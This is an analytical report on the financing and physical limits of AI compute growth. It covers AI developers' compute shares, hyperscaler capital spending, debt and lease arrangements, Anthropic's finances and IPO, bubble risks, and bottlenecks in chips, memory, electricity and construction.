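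Anthropic's accounts set an upper limit on average pay. Its operating costs for the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. Subtracting $8.95 billion for compute and at least $2.7 billion in fees to partners that resell Claude leaves at most about $5.3 billion for staff and everything else. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express, so this comes to roughly $1 million per employee for the half-year. Average pay was lower because the $5.3 billion also covers advertising, offices and lawyers. Leading researchers may earn much more than the average.

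High pay makes sense when each researcher controls a lot of compute. If a quarter of Anthropic's staff were researchers, its research compute in that half-year was about $9 million per researcher at an annual rate. A researcher whose choice of experiments made that compute 20% more productive would add about $1.8 million of value a year.

Meta followed this logic in 2025, when Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them as much compute as any rival had. But if Meta doubles a researcher's pay to hire them from OpenAI, the industry spends more for the same number of researchers. Some of the growth in research budgets therefore pays for higher salaries rather than more research.

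### How much of the world's compute the developers use

Even the largest developers use only part of the AI compute that exists. Epoch AI's estimates for the top five in December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
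| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The shares assume that the equivalent of 16 million H100s were running worldwide. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but cloud companies need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a three-month delay, which gives the total of 16 million, and concludes that the five developers probably used less than half. A six-month delay would reduce the total to 12 million and raise their share to 51%, although Google and Meta would then also have had fewer chips running. Other uses of AI compute include smaller language model developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, and the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see.

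A developer can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking compute from other users. If its share of the total is s, its compute grows by a factor g each year and the world's by a factor w, its share reaches S after

ln(S / s) / ln(g / w)

years. OpenAI and Anthropic together had close to 20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they reach 40% in about 2.4 years and 80% in 4.8 years. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's total grows at that rate, they reach 80% in just under three years.

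AI developers can gain computing power by renting chips that already exist. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is nearly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and it adds about a quarter to what Anthropic had then. But competition for existing chips also makes them more expensive. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

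### From total spending to research compute

A forecast of AI progress needs the amount of compute that goes into research, which depends on three things:

research compute = world AI compute × the developer's share × the fraction used for research

Total spending on AI mostly tracks the first of these, so it greatly overstates how much goes to research. Out of every 100 units of AI compute at the end of 2025, the five largest developers used about 38. If half to two thirds of that went to research, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, research used 19 to 25 units. If a tenth of the research compute went to final training runs, those runs used about two units.

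A developer's research compute can also grow faster or slower than its total compute. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, but research fell from about 74% of spending to between 50% and 64%, so its research compute grew only about 2.7 to 3.5 times. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose 3.8 times between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the part for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold.

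A developer can also make its final training runs bigger without spending more. If it raises their share of its research compute from 10% to 30%, it can train a model with three times as much compute. But this leaves less compute for the experiments it uses to work out what to train, and it can't realistically triple the share again, because that would leave only 10% for them.

None of these shifts can continue forever. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world's total grows 2.5 times, the difference comes from their rising share. Once that share stops rising, their compute will also grow only 2.5 times a year. If it stopped rising now, a forecaster who assumed three more years of quadrupling would expect the developers to have 64 times as much compute, but they would have about 16 times as much.

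To keep quadrupling after that point, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even with better chips, according to Epoch AI. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to exceed $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029.

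## Who finances the data centres, and what could stop the money

Spending of $4 trillion a year by 2029 would be more than five times what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Until recently, these companies could build data centres with the cash their businesses brought in. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in. The rest has to come from lenders, landlords, suppliers and new shareholders, who will keep providing money only while they expect AI to earn it back.

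### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Estimates of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026 run from about $203 billion to just over $210 billion. Most of the gap comes from finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. A company that signs one gets the building or equipment but pays little cash at the start. The higher estimate, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), includes these leases and is 84% more than a year earlier. The lower one, from the German article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), seems to count only cash purchases, though the article's figures for the four companies add up to $202 billion.

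| Company | Third quarter, cash purchases | Third quarter, with finance leases | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
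| Meta | $33.9 billion | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $202 billion | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The full-year plans mix the two methods, because Amazon forecasts cash spending and Microsoft includes finance leases. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to reach their targets.

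For earlier years, company accounts are more reliable than compilations. Stanford HAI's AI Index puts Google's 2025 capex at $150 billion, but Alphabet reported about $91 billion. Alphabet's later growth supports the lower figure. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 114% more than a year earlier, so it spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $96 billion a year at that rate. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

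Several forecasts for 2027 exceed $1 trillion, though they cover different companies. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports the credit rating agency Moody's estimate, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports Bank of America's. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives the figure from TrendForce, a market research firm, and the German article gives Nvidia's.

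| Forecaster | Companies counted | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | The four, Oracle and CoreWeave | Over $1 trillion |
| Bank of America | Hyperscalers | Up to $1.16 trillion |
| Nvidia | The five largest hyperscalers | About $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | The four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | Over $1.5 trillion |

Nvidia has an interest in high forecasts because it sells the chips, but forecasters have recently guessed too low. Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Analysts still expect the growth to end soon. Their average forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If they are right, the hyperscalers will supply little more than a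 quarter of the $4 trillion in 2029.

### When the cash ran out

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it pays for property and equipment. Epoch AI (2026) fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Their cash capex was growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by only 23%. If a company's operations bring in c times its capex, capex catches up after

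ln(c) / ln(1.70 / 1.23)

years. A company that brings in twice its capex has just over two years, and one that brings in 1.5 times has 15 months. For the five together, Epoch AI expected the lines to cross around the third quarter of 2026.

Amazon shows how quickly this can happen. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. It was $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, minus $7.6 billion in the twelve months to June and minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September, even though operations brought in $168.3 billion in that last period, 29% more than a year earlier (Amazon, 2026).

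Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European fine and a large bill for chip systems it was selling to others. Meta's was also negative. On Epoch AI's trend lines, free cash flow would not have turned negative until early 2027 at Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, though a single quarter can be misleading. Microsoft's was still positive, and the four companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before.

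A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. If it pays $60 billion for servers that last six years, its free cash flow falls by the full amount at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter. Its free cash flow had also been negative before, at -$23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). It later became positive again, but in 2026 Amazon was planning to spend even more the following year.

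### Bonds and leases

Large companies with good credit can borrow cheaply by selling bonds. The four and Oracle sold $218 billion of them in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. They sold $121 billion in the United States in all of 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Bank of America figures cited in *The Crossover* (Scenarica, 2026). New debt rose from 9% of the five companies' capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to FactSet's calculations (2026).

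Most of the five companies can borrow a good deal more. Four owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle owes much more because it is building capacity for OpenAI. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest level that counts as investment grade. Many funds are not allowed to hold bonds rated below that level, so another cut could make borrowing much more expensive.

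Leases let a hyperscaler get a data centre while somebody else borrows to build it. Meta, for example, has agreed to provide about $8 billion (20%) of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors provide the rest, and Meta starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029. FactSet puts the five companies' lease commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets at about $820 billion. Oracle's commitments run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capex for the 2027 financial year.

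Reported debt therefore gives a poor idea of what these companies owe. Moody's counts about $770 billion of debt at the five in mid-2026, and another $2.8 trillion of commitments, including leases and future purchases, that the debt figure mostly leaves out. If demand falls, a hyperscaler can cancel projects it hasn't started, but it still has to pay for most of what it has contracted for.

### Suppliers as guarantors

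AI developers have shorter financial histories than the hyperscalers, so lenders charge them more. A supplier that wants the sale can lower these borrowing costs by promising to cover part of the lenders' losses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes such a deal for more than a gigawatt of TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Anthropic will use.

Investors set up a separate company that borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. It does not cover losses on the other $4.5 billion.

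The protected lenders get 5.75% on most of their money, while the unprotected ones get 8.5%. On the $24 billion that pays 5.75%, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

Google supports Anthropic's data centres in a similar way. Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion to build five sites for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will rent the sites and supply their computing capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The $3.2 billion loan for one site, Lake Mariner, still has an interest rate of 7.75%, so lenders evidently see a risk of delays or default.

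### Selling shares

A company doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but the sale leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Alphabet sold or planned to sell $84.75 billion of shares in June 2026. Of that, $40 billion was mainly to pay taxes on employees' share awards, and the other $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The company and existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a record $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares this with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. About $79.4 billion of the proceeds went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private placement raised another $26 billion.

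At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

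### Anthropic's losses and commitments

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly more than in the whole first half of the year. But its computing bill grew by more than its revenue did, and it had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

Its net loss was far larger, at $23.29 billion, and totalled about $104 billion over the first nine months. Financial Express reports that most of the nine-month loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar obligations. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares. If the share price rises from $100 to $300, the company owes shares worth $3 billion, and accounting rules can require it to record a $2 billion loss even though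 it has paid out no cash.

Anthropic's net loss grew because investors thought the company was worth more. The same rise in value produced paper profits for its investors. In the second quarter, when Anthropic had a net loss of $66.3 billion, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Neither figure is much help in judging whether AI pays for itself, and Anthropic's small operating loss is a better guide.

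If half of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments fall due by the end of 2030, it will have to pay about $448 billion in four and a quarter years, or $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, it spent on compute at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, as it did that quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year to make those payments, compared with a run rate of $68 billion.

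Anthropic's cash at the end of June and the money from the share sales add up to about $237 billion, enough to pay $105 billion a year for more than two years without any revenue. Later payments are riskier, because the company can't know in 2026 how much computing power its customers will want in 2030.

### What a year's spending has to earn

An investor who puts K dollars into equipment that lasts n years, and wants a return of r a year, needs a yearly income of

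K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

after running costs. At a return of 10%, the roughly $730 billion of capex planned for 2026 has to bring in $193 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or $294 billion a year if it lasts three. A higher cost of capital matters much less than a shorter life. At 13%, the five-year figure rises only to about $208 billion.

These figures are calculated as if everything wore out as fast as chips. FactSet estimates that computing equipment makes up about 60% of the spending. If the other 40% goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the required income falls to $150 billion with five-year chips and $210 billion with three-year chips.

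AI data centres cost far less to run each year than to build. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If all $730 billion were spent on such sites, running them would cost about $17 billion a year.

The closest comparison is cloud companies' AI revenue. Customers worldwide spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of it on AI services, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). At that rate, spending on AI services is about $224 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 61% of the cloud market, and would receive $136 billion of that if their share of AI services is the same. Their combined capex for 2026 is about $590 billion, which has to earn $156 billion a year for five years to recover the investment with a 10%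 annual return.

AI revenue at the three companies therefore comes close to paying for one year of building. But it also has to pay for equipment they bought earlier, and each new year of spending adds to the total. If all the equipment had a five-year life, capex of $416 billion in 2025, $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 would together require about $570 billion a year in revenue by 2028. To reach that, cloud AI revenue across the whole industry would have to grow about two and a half times in two years.

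The comparison is too harsh in some respects. Amazon's capex includes robots and satellites, and Google and Meta use AI to improve advertising and search without charging for it separately. Cloud revenue growth has also risen for twelve quarters in a row. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. At that rate they would double in about two years. That would still not be enough unless AI services grew faster than the rest of the cloud business.

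### Is it a bubble?

Investment becomes a bubble when people pay for assets mainly because others are paying too, and the assets can't earn enough to justify the price. S&P Global (2026) says the turning point comes when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Companies then cut back for a while. People disagree about how close AI investment is to that point.

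One reason for doubt is the circular deals between AI developers and their suppliers. The buyers in Anthropic's private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which can profit when Anthropic uses more computing power. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic were spending about $90 billion a year on compute, some of it investors' money. If all of that spending went to cloud companies, it would be 40% of the industry's AI revenue. If investors stopped funding the two developers, cloud companies could lose revenue while their shares in the developers lost value.

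Outside customers are paying as well. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. Revenue on that scale can't come from a few suppliers passing money around, but a few suppliers and lenders could still all suffer losses together.

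Chips may also wear out or go out of date before they have paid for themselves. Investors such as Michael Burry argue that they last three or four years, while companies assume five or six. If $438 billion of computing equipment lasts three years instead of six, the yearly charge against profits rises from $73 billion to $146 billion. So far rental and second-hand prices support the longer estimates. FactSet notes that these prices have held up well even for Nvidia chips that came out three to six years ago, partly because computing power is in short supply. If the shortage ended because demand fell, old chips would lose their value just when their owners needed the income.

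AI models go out of date even faster. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI earned about $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. Computing took about $4 billion of that, leaving $2 billion, much less than the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the release. The research was not necessarily wasted, because later models can build on it. Anthropic also had a much better margin on serving customers, 85% in the first half of 2026.

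Slower growth may be the most serious problem, because most of the contracts assume that revenue will keep rising. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from about 150% in the second. At that pace it would still more than quadruple in a year, and much slower growth would be enough to meet the commitments. But if growth slowed by the same proportion again, it would fall to about 15% a quarter, or 75% a year. Anthropic would then reach $180 billion of yearly revenue in a little under two years.

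*AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a business and rely on its future income to repay the debt. Dubach considers what would happen if the cost of running AI fell a hundredfold before the equipment had paid for itself. Customers would have to use a hundred times as much AI to keep the data centres full, and if they used only ten times as much, nine tenths of the capacity would stand idle. The comparison fits Oracle better than Microsoft or Alphabet, which have large profitable businesses to fall back on.

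Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent nearly all of that amount, much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. They provided $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom. Epoch AI reasons that if lenders did this when Anthropic was much smaller, they should be willing to finance larger projects now.

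That is good evidence for the next year or so, but weaker for the rest of the decade. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost about $690 billion, and guarantees on the same terms would expose Broadcom to losses of up to $580 billion. Lenders would have less reason to trust a guarantee that large, especially since many of the loans could fail together. Moody's expects that if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, rising debt and higher financing costs will eventually slow spending, mainly at companies with less financial flexibility.

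Shareholders can also apply pressure before lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, reducing its market value by about $500 billion, as Chittum reports. Weak search revenue was part of the reason. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose by about 4%. None of the companies cut its plans for 2027 in response.

### Railways, telecoms and what a crash would leave

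The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so the four companies' planned capex for 2026 equals about 2.3% of it. Spending of $1.16 trillion in 2027 would be about 3.5%. Railway building in Britain peaked at around 7% of national income in 1847, and investment by American telecoms companies peaked at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000. As a share of the economy, AI spending is therefore already larger than telecoms investment was at its peak, but well below railway building. The comparison is rough because the four companies also build abroad and other companies build AI data centres too.

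If the four companies' capex kept growing by 70% a year and the economy by 5%, their capex would reach 7% of American GDP in a little over two years. Britain's railway boom shows that a country can invest that much, though perhaps not for long. At the level analysts expect for 2028 to 2030, capex would stay at about 3% of GDP.

Both earlier booms left infrastructure that people went on using. Many British shareholders lost money on railways that carried passengers for more than a century. Global Crossing, which had built a network of undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002, but its cables stayed in service under new owners. Spare fibre later made internet traffic cheaper for companies that had not paid to lay the fibre.

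AI data centres would leave less behind. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years and its data centre assets to last between seven and 40. If 60% of the $730 billion is spent on computing equipment, only about $290 billion pays for things that could still be useful in ten years, such as buildings and power connections. Trained models and published methods would also survive, though researchers would have less money to improve them.

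The chips would probably keep running for years after a crash. To earn 10% over five years, the owner of the one-gigawatt data centre that Epoch AI analysed needs about $10.9 billion a year, but only $0.9 billion of that covers running costs. Even if the rental price fell by 90%, the owner would lose less by keeping the chips on than by switching them off. A crash would therefore make computing power cheap for universities and small companies, but developers that depend on ever larger data centres would have to manage with existing ones.

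## Turning money into computing power: chips, electricity and construction time

While the money keeps coming, the computing power it buys depends on how much companies spend and how much compute each dollar gets them. The two growth rates multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

If spending grows 1.7-fold a year, in line with the trend in the big cloud companies' capex, and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold, compute grows about 2.4-fold a year. The latest measurements put growth in compute per dollar slightly higher. Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, and the result rose by 45% a year. At that rate, compute grows just under 2.5-fold a year.

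Chip sales have grown at the same rate since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to Epoch AI. After inflation, compute per dollar rises 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. If spending stays on trend, that range implies that compute will grow 2.2 to 2.7 times a year.

Compute per dollar improves in spurts, when buyers move to a new generation of chips. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Adding up Epoch AI's estimates for 24 types of chip shows how much these shifts matter.

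| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |

Most of the growth in 2024 came from extra money, while more than half of the growth in 2025 came from better chips. A forecaster who looked only at spending would have expected a much sharper slowdown. The 3.1 figure also depends on how one measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI's count of newly installed compute, which uses a different measure, grew 2.7 times in 2025.

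Chip buyers also pay for memory and for the links between chips, which have improved faster than peak speed. Running AI agents depends heavily on both. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

The identity also implies that if spending stopped growing, as analysts expect it to after 2027, the compute bought each year would still triple in three years, given the usual gain in compute per dollar. If annual compute purchases instead grew 2.5 times a year, they would increase almost sixteenfold over the same period.

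A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's only while the developer can keep increasing its share of the total, and OpenAI's plans already imply slower growth. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts (GW). It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and computing power by a factor of about 3.3, compared with about four in 2025.

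### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, based on a model of a typical American site with Nvidia GB200 systems. To compare building costs with running costs, the model spreads the cost of each purchase over its useful life and adds the cost of capital. The yearly total is $8.5 billion, of which servers make up 60%. Working backwards from these figures gives an approximate breakdown of the $38 billion.

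| Item | Cost up front | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity, staff, maintenance and other running costs | – | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. It is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

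Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt range from $35 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimates $35 billion and Nvidia $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspects that Nvidia is thinking of later chips, which cost more per gigawatt but also do more work.

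Anthropic's financing deals provide a rough check. Epoch AI puts the combined capacity of the five Fluidstack sites at 1.43 GW, so the loans for them come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Another $34.5 billion of loans is for slightly more than a gigawatt of Google chips, which brings the total to at most $45 billion per gigawatt, near the middle of the range.

At $38 billion per gigawatt, the roughly $730 billion that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 would buy 19 GW. At Nvidia's prices it would buy 12 to 15 GW. The true figure is lower in either case, because capex also pays for warehouses, ordinary servers, upkeep and capacity that will open later. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel, reports, for example, that Google's 2026 budget includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction for 2027.

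If a quarter of the $730 billion goes to things other than AI, and a fifth of the rest to later projects, the remaining $438 billion buys about 11.5 GW of capacity. Some of the capacity that opens in 2026 was paid for in 2025, so the amount that comes online would be somewhat higher. But because budgets are growing by 70% a year, companies spend more in 2026 on future sites than they spent in 2025 on sites opening in 2026.

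### Advanced chips and packaging

A company can spend the $38 billion only if suppliers have the parts to sell. An AI chip needs a processor, memory and a package that joins them, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be made. Suppose factories can package 12 million AI chips a year, each chip needs eight stacks of memory, and memory makers can produce 80 million stacks. That is enough memory for only 10 million chips. Another packaging plant would not raise that number, and if buyers had 30% more to spend, they would mostly bid up the price of memory.

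Processors, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* shows that packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Leading AI chips use CoWoS, a packaging method from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that sets the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the two.

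Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. An AI company can therefore get more processors without waiting for a new factory by outbidding phone and laptop makers. It can't get more packaging this way, because AI chips already use nearly all of it.

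Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for machines and more time to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. Building a new leading-edge factory takes four or five years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest patterns on a chip. Making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, requires about 3.5 of these machines, according to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, another summary of Patel's views. On that estimate, making 20 GW in a year would occupy 70 machines.

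Still, output can jump when a company has secured its supplies in advance. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Buyers can also get more compute for their money by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance in late 2025 as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Google pays its manufacturing partners close to the cost of production, so an outside customer would save less. A cheaper chip still needs the same scarce packaging and memory.

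### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor. Without it, the processor would be idle much of the time for lack of data. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. The increase shows how exposed chip buyers are to memory prices, but it doesn't measure the shortage directly, because part of it comes from newer chips carrying more memory.

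If memory became 50% more expensive, the components of a chip would cost about 32% more. If chipmakers raised their prices by the same proportion, the gain in compute per dollar that year would shrink from the usual 45% to about 10%. Nvidia could absorb some of the increase by accepting a lower margin, but it has little reason to while customers are waiting for chips.

Memory makers can convert lines that produce ordinary memory for phones and computers, which makes those products more expensive. To expand output further, they need new factories, which take more than two years to build. Patel counts memory and processors among the main limits in 2026. More money can move a buyer up the queue immediately, especially if the buyer pays in advance, but it can't add much to world supply before 2028.

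The pressure comes largely from people using AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for model-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (*AI scaling*). It later estimated from memory supply that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if all the agents used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. A memory shortage therefore limits how many people can use the best models more directly than it limits training.

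### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's model site uses 1.14 times as much power as its computers alone and runs at 71% of capacity on average. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total yearly cost. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore make computing only 7% more expensive.

A delay in getting electricity costs far more than the electricity itself, because servers and networking for one gigawatt cost $5.8 billion a year, nearly ten times the electricity bill, whether or not they have power. A company will therefore pay well above the normal price for electricity that arrives sooner, for example by installing gas turbines on site. But turbine makers have queues too, as Google's deposits for 2028 and 2029 suggest.

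Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it. The local utility has to check whether its network can carry the load, and often has to add lines and substations first. A developer can avoid much of the wait by renting a site that already has a connection. Anthropic has spread its five sites over several developers for this reason, and work on them can go ahead at the same time. Renting these sites leaves fewer connected ones for other companies.

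The United States has 27 power plants larger than 2.5 GW, and utilities have already promised much of their output to other customers. The most recent plants above 3 GW took about five years to build. Gas or solar plants for a large data centre might take three to five years from the decision to build.

People disagree about whether power will be the main limit. In 2024, Epoch AI expected it to be the first limit reached. Patel thinks the United States can expand its power supply fairly easily and that chipmaking machines are the harder problem. So far, the growth of the largest sites fits his view better. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more were due to open in 2026.

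The record for computing capacity in a single data center has grown even faster, doubling every seven months, because each watt now provides more computation. But the next record may take longer. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expects no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Total computing capacity can still grow in the meantime as developers add sites.

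### Construction and permits

The largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion site is taking much longer. Its first phase should open in early 2028, and the full site may take until 2029 or 2030. Companies usually build large sites in phases and can start using the first buildings while work continues on the others.

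Companies can build faster by paying for night shifts, factory-made sections and equipment ordered before the site is ready. They can also offer higher wages to attract electricians and engineers from other projects. But an electrician's apprenticeship takes about four years, so if every company raises wages at the same time, much of the extra money goes to higher pay for existing workers. In 2026, Microsoft blamed part of its lower spending on other companies delivering capacity late.

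Construction costs differ between countries, but not by enough to determine where compute is cheapest. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates them at $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. Building a gigawatt site in China would therefore save $4 billion, which is about a tenth of Epoch AI's total cost for such a site and a sixth of the cost of its computing hardware.

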